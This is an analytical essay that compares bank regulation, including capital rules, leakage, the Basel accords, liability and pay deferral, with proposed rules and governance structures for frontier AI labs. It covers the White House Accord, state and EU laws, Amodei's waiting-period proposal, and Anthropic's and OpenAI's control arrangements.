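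Regulatory leakage occurs when an activity moves to firms or places that a rule doesn't cover. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) measured it in Britain, where supervisors set a separate capital requirement for each bank between 1998 and 2007. Local branches of foreign banks were exempt because they answered to regulators in their home countries.

When a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, its loan growth fell by roughly 6 to 8 percentage points. Foreign branches then lent more to the same parts of the economy, which offset about a third of the reduction. The estimated fall could be too large if supervisors were tougher on banks that were about to lend less anyway, but the researchers argue that the requirements depended more on how well a bank was run than on the quality of its loans.

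Even with one third lost to leakage, two thirds of the effect remains. International rules have since reduced the leakage through reciprocity: when one country raises its countercyclical buffer, regulators elsewhere apply the higher buffer to their own banks' lending in that country.

Lending can also move to firms that are not banks. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) studied large loans to American companies, which several lenders usually share. They used unexpected details in the post-crisis capital rules and found that banks short of capital kept less of each loan, while investment funds and other non-banks took more. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found that non-banks' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They attributed about 60% of this growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30% to better technology.

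This may be an improvement if the new lender cannot suffer a run. A fund whose investors cannot withdraw their money for ten years is arguably a safer owner of a risky loan than a bank that must repay depositors on demand. But Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that after American regulators discouraged banks in 2013 from lending to heavily indebted companies, non-banks took over much of this lending and borrowed more from banks. Some of the risk could therefore return to the banks.

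### Why countries agreed on a minimum

Countries compete much as banks do. In the 1980s the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital after their losses in Latin America, but the banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese banks, which held less. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard in 1987. The agreement put pressure on other countries, whose banks wanted to keep doing business in New York and London. In 1988 a committee of regulators meeting in Basel, Switzerland, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets.

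The accord did not clearly make competition fairer. One of its aims was to reduce Japanese banks' advantage, but Wagster (1996) found in an event study of the negotiations that shareholders in those banks gained nearly a third. This may be partly because the final terms let the banks count some of their unrealised profits on shares as capital.

Adjusting for risk gave banks another way round the rule. An ordinary company loan counted in full, while a home loan had a risk weight of 50%, so $100 million of home loans needed $4 million of capital. From 2001 American regulators gave the safest grade of mortgage security a weight of 20%. A bank that exchanged its home loans for such securities then needed only $1.6 million, even if the same kind of loans backed them.

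The second Basel accord, in 2004, let large banks estimate risk with their own models. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found that German banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans under the new method defaulted more often, although the banks reported them as safer. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the real risk.

Regulators responded with cruder limits that are harder to manipulate. The third accord requires banks to hold capital of at least 3% of their total assets, however risky those assets are, and a later revision limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement. A more refined measure can distinguish safe loans from dangerous ones, but it also gives banks more room to choose a convenient answer. Rules for AI involve the same choice between crude and refined measures.

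### What the AI rules cover

To remove the penalty on caution, an AI rule should cover every lab that could take a careful lab's business. It should also limit speed, because labs compete on speed. Outsiders must be able to check compliance, and it must be hard to move the activity somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Limit on speed | Who checks | Likely leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
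| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None | Auditors hired by the companies | Companies that did not sign |
| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | None | State officials, using the labs' reports | Weaker promises by the labs |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply models in the EU | Indirect | The EU's AI Office | Models kept for internal use |
| Amodei's proposal | Every frontier lab, if it became law | A wait of 60–90 days, and power to block training | Evaluators inside the labs | Research with older models, and labs abroad |

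Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in *AISN #83* as the companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not among them. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the president called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing some of what it contains.

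The accord initially had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Trump expects the companies to be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have the expertise and a motive to expose cheating, but none of the accord's four steps gives them access to each other's models. The auditors will have access, but the labs will pay them, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. An auditor has only six possible clients, so it loses a large part of its business if one leaves.

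Even good audits might reduce danger less than hoped. When Gan makes safety research more productive in the race model, the labs respond by going faster, which cancels 26–34% of the gain.

### Laws that make labs keep their own promises

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the labs.

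New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have worked somewhat like a loan-to-value limit, by preventing any lab from winning customers with a model below the standard. The governor then negotiated a final text closer to California's.

Both laws instead let a lab decide how strict its framework is. In California, a lab that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate. Such a small penalty will rarely change what a lab does, but it gives a lab slightly more reason to promise less. The arrangement resembles letting banks estimate their own risks without the 8% minimum. Its main benefit is that funders, staff and regulators can see when a lab weakens its rules.

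The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Any company that supplies a very capable general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, must test the model, reduce any serious risks to society, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide sales in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more.

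A fine of three per cent of a year's sales is about 11 days of sales, so a lab that expected to gain more than that by skipping a test might prefer to pay. The AI Office can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a much stronger threat. But the duties mostly depend on a company supplying the model in Europe. A lab could still use a stronger model internally to build the next one, which is the use that matters most in models of the AI race.

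### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 covers internal use. In June he had called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* also called for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control the general pace.

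The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new frontier model to help develop the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the only way to make everyone comply is to "mandate it in law".

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, shorter than the one it thinks all labs should observe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference partly to pressure from investors. Pressure from rivals could explain it just as well, and Amodei describes the shorter wait as a first step that may be extended. Whatever the cause, the difference is unusually clear evidence that a lab acting alone will adopt a weaker rule than the one it thinks every lab should follow.

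The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no accident had prompted it to. This is closer to a voluntary and costly pause than anything Anthropic had done before. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced both measures, so investors did not obviously punish it for them. But the company also announced its discoveries in cryptography that day, and the shares had swung widely since the listing, falling below the offer price of $83 the week before.

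Even the full 60-day wait would slow the race only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little because they could keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

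Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require a wait of almost six months. It would probably require more, since each additional day of waiting achieves less. In Gan's calculations, which are only a rough guide here, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66% if all three labs took about four months longer to finish. That is a large benefit for one rule, but Gan's common rule slows the labs much more and lowers the probability to 6%.

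Critics of the 14-day version think it is almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that models might reach a dangerous level after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, if nothing else changed.

A lab could also use the rule's definitions to avoid the wait. It might declare training finished later than it was, or improve a model in small steps and argue that no step produced a new model. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so a lab slightly behind the leader would not have to wait. If a law used the same definition, the leader would lose part of its lead with every new model. That might discourage racing by making a lead less valuable, but it would also make the rule unattractive to any lab that expected to be first.

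Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains how Amodei would enforce the wider framework. Evaluators would work inside the labs, much as bank examiners work inside banks. A government agency could stop a training run or a release if a model was too capable for its safeguards. This power would limit how fast labs could move much more tightly than the waiting period would.

Amodei now prefers limits based on a model's capabilities to a cap on the computing power used for research, because capability limits reward a lab for making its models safer. Bank regulators once preferred risk weights for a similar reason. But a capability limit depends on tests that a lab might influence and that outsiders may struggle to interpret, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Computing power is a cruder measure of danger, but it would be harder for a lab to hide. The choice also matters to funders. Parekh points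 out that a cap on computing power, unlike a capability limit, would directly reduce demand for chips, so Nvidia might accept a capability limit more readily.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Labs would raise the limits only after proving their safeguards. According to Parekh, OpenAI's leaders did not say who would enforce the limits, so a lab that kept to them would still have to trust its rivals to do the same.

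### Whether the labs would capture the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself, for instance by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's plan, arguing that big labs can absorb fixed compliance costs that start-ups can't.

The arithmetic supports him if the rules apply to everyone. A compliance bill of $100 million a year would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate, but half those of a start-up with annual sales of $200 million. A threshold like California's largely solves this problem by exempting small companies from the main duties. The exemption could also leave some risky models outside those duties, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially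 those that anyone can download and alter.

Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when it asked everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks that Trump is wrong to reject regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

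Karpf has a point, since a slowdown that affects every lab equally preserves the leader's position. But some details of Amodei's plan would hurt the leader. The waiting period would most affect whoever trains the best models. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. The power to block training is easier to abuse, because an agency that relied on the leading labs for expertise might set standards that only they could meet. The second Basel accord benefited large banks in this way. It let banks use their own risk models, which was of little use to small banks that could not afford to build them.

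A rule can serve the leading firms and still reduce danger. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep the labs from writing the tests or choosing the evaluators, but it is not evidence that they can safely be left to slow down on their own. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks told the labs in September to go ahead and slow down without waiting for anyone's permission, and that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also put the responsibility on companies. Leaving the decision to the labs would keep the penalty for being the first to slow down.

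Amodei believes competition can help spread responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it afterwards. This is his own impression, and it reflects well on his company. He also calls for a law, which implies that he does not expect competition to be enough.

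### Agreements between competitors

American competition law usually forbids rivals to restrict output together, which could prevent labs from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of certain joint research and standard-setting. Under this approach, an agreement about safety tests or the pace of research would be easier to defend than one about prices. But even the companies' regular meetings to set standards under the White House Accord may raise legal concerns.

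Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, and Saunders writes that it had already drafted the bill the labs wanted by September. House leaders instead scheduled a vote on who pays for data centres' electricity connections. If a law limited how fast labs could develop AI, they would not need an exemption because they would not have to agree on anything, just as banks do not break competition law by all holding the minimum capital.

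No such law seems likely soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that senators are preparing a broad AI bill. But the bill would need the signature of a president who promised in September to "never stifle" the technology.

### Rivals abroad and models anyone can download

Trump's main objection is that China would overtake the United States. This is the same kind of leakage as in Britain, with Chinese labs in place of foreign branches. Its seriousness depends on how far Chinese labs trail American ones. If a rule delayed American labs by four months, a Chinese lab that had been two months behind would take the lead, but one that had been six months behind would not.

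Leakage could also do more harm in AI than it did in British banking, where the rule kept most of its effect. If one uncontrolled AI could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a single capable lab outside the rule might undo most of the benefit. The rule would still help if it delayed the first lab to build such an AI.

The Basel accord came about after two countries with important markets agreed on a standard and made it hard for others to stay out. AI rules could spread in a similar way. The EU already applies its AI rules to foreign companies that want European customers, and the United States could do the same. But access to the American market gives no leverage over a model that a Chinese lab uses only at home, or one that a government wants for its army. Compliance would also be harder to check. Bank regulators could rely on audited accounts, and a country could hide a training run more easily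 than a bank could hide its loans.

Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the two countries have so far agreed only on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate while America was ahead.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to regulate. A rule can bind the developer before publication, but afterwards no regulator can make every user wait 60 days or install a filter. A lab under restrictions might also lose customers to a free model from a country without such rules.

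In Gan's model, openness would slow the race. If every lab published all its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so the prize for speed would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so each would bear all the danger it added. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without a regulator to enforce it. Real labs, however, publish late and keep their most valuable methods secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they released. Releasing an open AI model months after the private ones therefore leaves most of the prize for speed in place and spreads the technology beyond the reach of any rule.

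## Liability, pay and control inside the firm

Congress seems unlikely to bind every lab soon, so much depends on the people who run each one. Some banks and investment funds have made owners and managers pay for losses that appear years later, and some have protected managers from clients and shareholders who want quick results. A lab could adopt many of these arrangements without waiting for its rivals, but somebody usually has the power to undo them.

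### Future profit as a reason for care

A bank's charter value is the future profit it would lose by failing. Suppose a bank expects to earn $100 million a year for as long as it survives. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth $1 billion today. A gamble that adds $30 million to this year's expected profit but brings a 5% chance of failure is not worth taking, because it costs an average of $50 million in charter value. If new competitors halve the bank's yearly profit, the gamble costs only $25 million and becomes worth taking.

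Keeley (1990) used this idea to explain why so many American banks failed in the 1980s, after governments relaxed the rules that protected banks from competition. Banks with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital and paid less to borrow from large uninsured depositors, who presumably thought them safer. But good management could explain both the value and the safety. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) point out that competition lowers the interest borrowers pay, which makes them less likely to default.

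Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) show that a capital requirement has two opposite effects on a bank's caution. The requirement makes the owners more careful by putting more of their money at risk. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits and gives the owners less to protect. They suggest limiting the interest banks may offer depositors, which would keep those profits high.

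On this theory, a lab worth $1.5 trillion should be extremely careful, but that depends on where its value comes from. Suppose that going faster adds a 2% chance of an accident that ruins the lab. If the $1.5 trillion comes from customers who will stay whether or not the lab speeds up, going faster lowers its expected value to $1.47 trillion. But suppose the $1.5 trillion is made up of $600 billion of secure value and a 50% chance of a $1.8 trillion prize, which is three times as much, the ratio Gan assumes in the race model. If going faster raises the chance of winning to 55%, the lab's expected value rises to about $1.56 trillion, even after allowing for the risk of an accident.

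The two labs have opposite incentives even though their valuations are the same. Charter value made banks careful because they could keep it by carrying on as before. A lab that must win a race to earn its future profits has a reason to hurry, and that reason gets stronger as the potential profits grow.

### When owners can lose more than their shares

Shareholders normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. Until the 1930s, many American bank shareholders had double liability. If the bank failed, they could have to pay an additional amount, up to the face value of their shares.

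Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of earning $12 per $100 share and a 10% chance of losing $150. An ordinary shareholder can lose at most $100, so they gain 80 cents on average. With double liability, the shareholder bears the whole $150 loss, so they lose $4.20 on average. Grossman (2001) compared states with different liability rules and found that banks with double liability took fewer risks in calm periods, but not when financial distress was widespread.

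States with different liability rules may also differ in other ways. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses a better comparison, from New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

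Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. Koudijs and colleagues report that the effect was strongest among bankers with wives from relatively wealthy families. Bankers who married later were probably younger, which might explain some of the effect, but age alone would not obviously make it stronger among those with wealthier wives.

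Liability might also have stopped bankers from funding good but risky projects. Koudijs and colleagues looked at whether about 1,000 manufacturers used steam power, which needed a large investment. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam power, but it made no difference whether the local bankers had married before or after the law. Steam power is only one kind of investment, but the result is encouraging for those who fear liability would stifle useful work.

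These findings seem to conflict with the evidence from 2008, when bank chiefs with large shareholdings were no more careful than others. One difference is that shareholders have no limit on their gains and can lose only the value of their shares, while the New England bankers could lose family property unrelated to the bank. Many bankers in 2008 also didn't expect a loss, which weakens any deterrent.

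Extra liability for AI labs would be easiest to impose on founders and senior executives. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares. Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a serious accident made the shares worthless, a founder could still keep the money from any shares they had already sold. A rule that put that money at risk would resemble the older marriage law.

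### Making staff wait for their pay

Most bank employees have no liability for the bank's debts, so after 2008 regulators tried to influence them through their pay. Deferral makes staff wait several years for part of a bonus, and the bank can cancel that part if losses appear. A clawback makes them return money they have already received. A bonus cap limits the bonus relative to salary. The European Union introduced a cap in 2014, normally equal to a year's fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' consent.

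Banks could largely avoid the cap by raising salaries. A banker with a salary of €500,000 and a bonus of €1.5 million could receive €1 million of each instead. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found that banks raised executives' fixed pay to compensate, but found no reduction in risk-taking. The change may even have made banks more fragile, because a bank can cut bonuses in a bad year but still owes salaries. Britain abolished its version of the cap in 2023.

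The results for deferral are better but mixed. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) found that banks became less risky under British pay rules that emphasised deferral, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that when American companies voluntarily adopted clawbacks, which applied to false accounts, managers manipulated their accounts less but did more to raise reported earnings through legal business decisions, such as cutting research.

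Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) show in a model that moderate pay deferral reliably improves risk management only if managers have good job offers elsewhere, and that very strict deferral backfires. AI researchers certainly have such offers, but a new employer can replace the pay that someone forfeits by leaving. British regulators saw banks doing this and extended their rules so that the replacement pay could be cancelled too. A single lab cannot impose such a rule on a rival.

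Suppose a lab gives the people who approve a model $2 million of shares each, which they keep only if the model causes no serious accident within four years. Three of them leave after a year for a rival that gives each of them $2 million of its own shares. They now lose nothing if the model causes a serious accident. The condition also makes the first lab's pay less attractive than that of rivals whose shares vest within months.

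The lab would also need to decide what counts as an accident and who was to blame, and it could abuse that power. OpenAI once threatened to take back departing employees' shares in order to keep them quiet. A clawback is therefore safer if it applies only to narrowly defined conduct, such as hiding a test result, and someone outside management decides when to use it.

### Risk officers with real power

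A bank can also give more authority to the people whose job is to object. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the risk management of large American bank groups, giving higher scores for features such as a chief risk officer who was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, and an experienced risk committee that met often. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over 1995–2010, higher scores were associated with lower tail risk the following year.

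It is hard to tell whether powerful risk officers make banks safer. A cautious board may hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli looked at changes within the same bank over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. But a new, more careful chief executive could still have strengthened the risk officer and cut the risks in the same year. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive, but a more cautious board or chief executive could explain that result too.

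AI labs have similar posts, which vary on these measures. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision on safeguards to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. In 2024 the company had appointed Jared Kaplan, a founder who also led its scientific work, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder in that post is hard to ignore or dismiss, unlike Lehman's Antoncic, but one who also leads the research is not independent of the work that needs checking.

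### Money that cannot leave

Giannetti and Kahraman (2018) found that hedge funds with strong limits on withdrawals, such as lock-ups that stop clients from taking money out for a set period, bought more underpriced shares than other hedge funds. This is what we would expect if fear of withdrawals discourages managers from buying early.

Michael Burry bet against subprime mortgages from 2005 through his fund, Scion Capital. The bet lost money at first, and when clients tried to leave in 2006, he used a clause in their contract to keep their money in it. Some threatened to sue. The clause let him hold the bet until it made a very large profit in 2007, but it didn't save the fund, which he closed the following year.

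The length of a lock-up also matters. In the earlier example of a sceptical fund, rivals boomed for three years and crashed in the fourth. A three-year lock-up would have let clients withdraw just before the crash, when the fund looked worst.

Investors largely cannot withdraw money a lab has already raised, but they may be able to withhold money it has yet to receive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a pause Anthropic could afford. Whatever Google intended, the condition discourages caution because a pause that reduced sales could also reduce funding.

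Anthropic's debts would keep growing during a pause. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for computing equipment. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it used the full amount, it would owe about $50 billion two years later. A lab that wanted to be able to pause could instead ask for terms that continued its funding and stopped interest during a safety delay.

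### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a pause that reduced the share price would cost them nothing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They also receive advance notice of some decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But they have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they have to work through the directors they choose.

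That control was weaker in practice shortly before the share sale. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board, so it had chosen only half of the sitting directors. According to loops, the chief executive, Amodei, could normally break a tie. If the trust's directors had voted for a pause and the other three against it, he could have decided the vote.

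Anthropic's founders have a separate share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions, and selling more stock cannot dilute it. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* says the share is meant to protect against pressure from outside shareholders. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share follows the public's votes, and it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders can give away nearly all their other shares without losing control. Rijo adds that Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

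Founder control doesn't generally seem to have cost investors money. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that shares in technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control, so the control may not have caused the higher returns.

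The founders' share protects a decision to pause only if the founders want one. It would protect a decision to race equally well.

Investors may be able to remove the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by its outside lawyers, explains that a supermajority of shareholders can amend it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that this could make the trust meaningless. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines an older charter that set one of its thresholds for changes at 85% of the votes.

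The founders' share makes investors much less likely to remove the trust, although how much less depends on which votes count. If the founders' 50.1% of the vote counts, nobody can reach a supermajority without them. If only ordinary shares count, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company, so nearly every other owner would have to agree to reach 85% without them. The power to remove the trust may therefore have moved from investors towards the managers whom the trust is supposed to check.

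Employees also have a small formal role through a class of shares they receive that carries votes on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans to use this class as a tie-breaker on some of those matters. Staff who join a competitor lose these shares, so a rival cannot gain votes by hiring them.

Public benefit status adds little that outsiders can enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not people the company's AI might harm, can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's purpose. The status mainly gives directors a legal defence if shareholders object to a cautious decision.

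### OpenAI's foundation and the ice-cream precedent

OpenAI's charitable foundation appoints every director of the company. Its safety and security committee can veto decisions that affect safety, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). When the company restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general required its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety questions. On paper, this is a stronger duty than Anthropic's directors have.

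But the foundation's directors are less separate from management. Gioino reports that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, believes Altman chose the current board. Gioino also notes that nearly all the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. The foundation owns about 26% of the company (*AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*). At February's valuation of $730 billion, a pause that cut the company's value by a fifth would have reduced the foundation's stake by about $38 billion, which it could otherwise give away.

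| Arrangement | Who can change or override it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | A supermajority of shareholders, probably only with the founders' help |
| Anthropic's founders' share | The founders; it ends if too few remain |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | The board and a majority of votes together, under Delaware's default rules |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | The foundation's own directors, if two state attorneys general allow it |
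| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's directors, under the same supervision |

Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that guardians who can overrule investors may damage both the company and their own cause. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and protected the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell there permanently. Unilever then separated its ice-cream business, and the new parent company imposed term limits that removed three of the directors, while the others resigned.

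OpenAI's board met a similar end in November 2023. In both cases the guardians had legal authority, but whoever held the money, staff or assets could bypass them. Fried therefore prefers Anthropic's trust, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will compromise before a crisis. That is sensible advice for keeping a company together, but it also means the trust is likely to give way on the decisions investors dislike most, probably including a long pause.

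Formal control has tended to weaken when a company needed money, though three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and an ice cream company is a poor comparison for an AI lab. Fried and Reiter quote OpenAI's warning to early investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Later investors did not see it that way and wanted the profit limit removed.

### Accidents larger than the company

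Courts can already make labs pay for some harm. Gioino mentions several lawsuits over deaths blamed on ChatGPT. From 9 December 2026, an EU directive makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable for injuries without proof of negligence. Liability for harm on this scale should work much as it does for other companies.

Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of a $15 trillion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. It prevents $15 billion of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But the owners of a lab worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, however much damage the accident does, so the measure saves them only $1.5 billion on average and they should refuse it.

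Nobody could sue after an accident that killed everyone. The founders would also die, a greater personal loss than any court could impose. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Anthropic continues to build AI. More liability would not change the company's view that if a careful lab stops alone, careless labs will determine how fast AI develops.

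Weil (2024) proposes making labs pay earlier, through extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.01% chance of causing the $15 trillion one. The lab would be unable to pay $13.5 trillion of the larger loss, and a 0.01% chance of that shortfall gives an expected unpaid loss of $1.35 billion. A court could make the lab account for this by adding $135 billion, which it could afford, to the damages for the smaller accident, since a 1% chance of paying that sum also averages $1.35 billion. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and judges would have to guess how close the accident came to being a catastrophe.

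Compulsory insurance would give labs another reason to be careful, if insurers charged dangerous labs more. But little cover is available. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it doubts the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for the worst accidents.

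American nuclear power had the same problem in 1957, when private insurers would cover only part of a possible disaster. Congress limited the operators' liability and later made them share it. Each plant now buys its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, every operator has to contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. That is 1% of Anthropic's value at its share sale, so labs could afford a much larger pool. Labs sharing a pool would also have a financial reason to inspect each other, since each would pay for its rivals' accidents.
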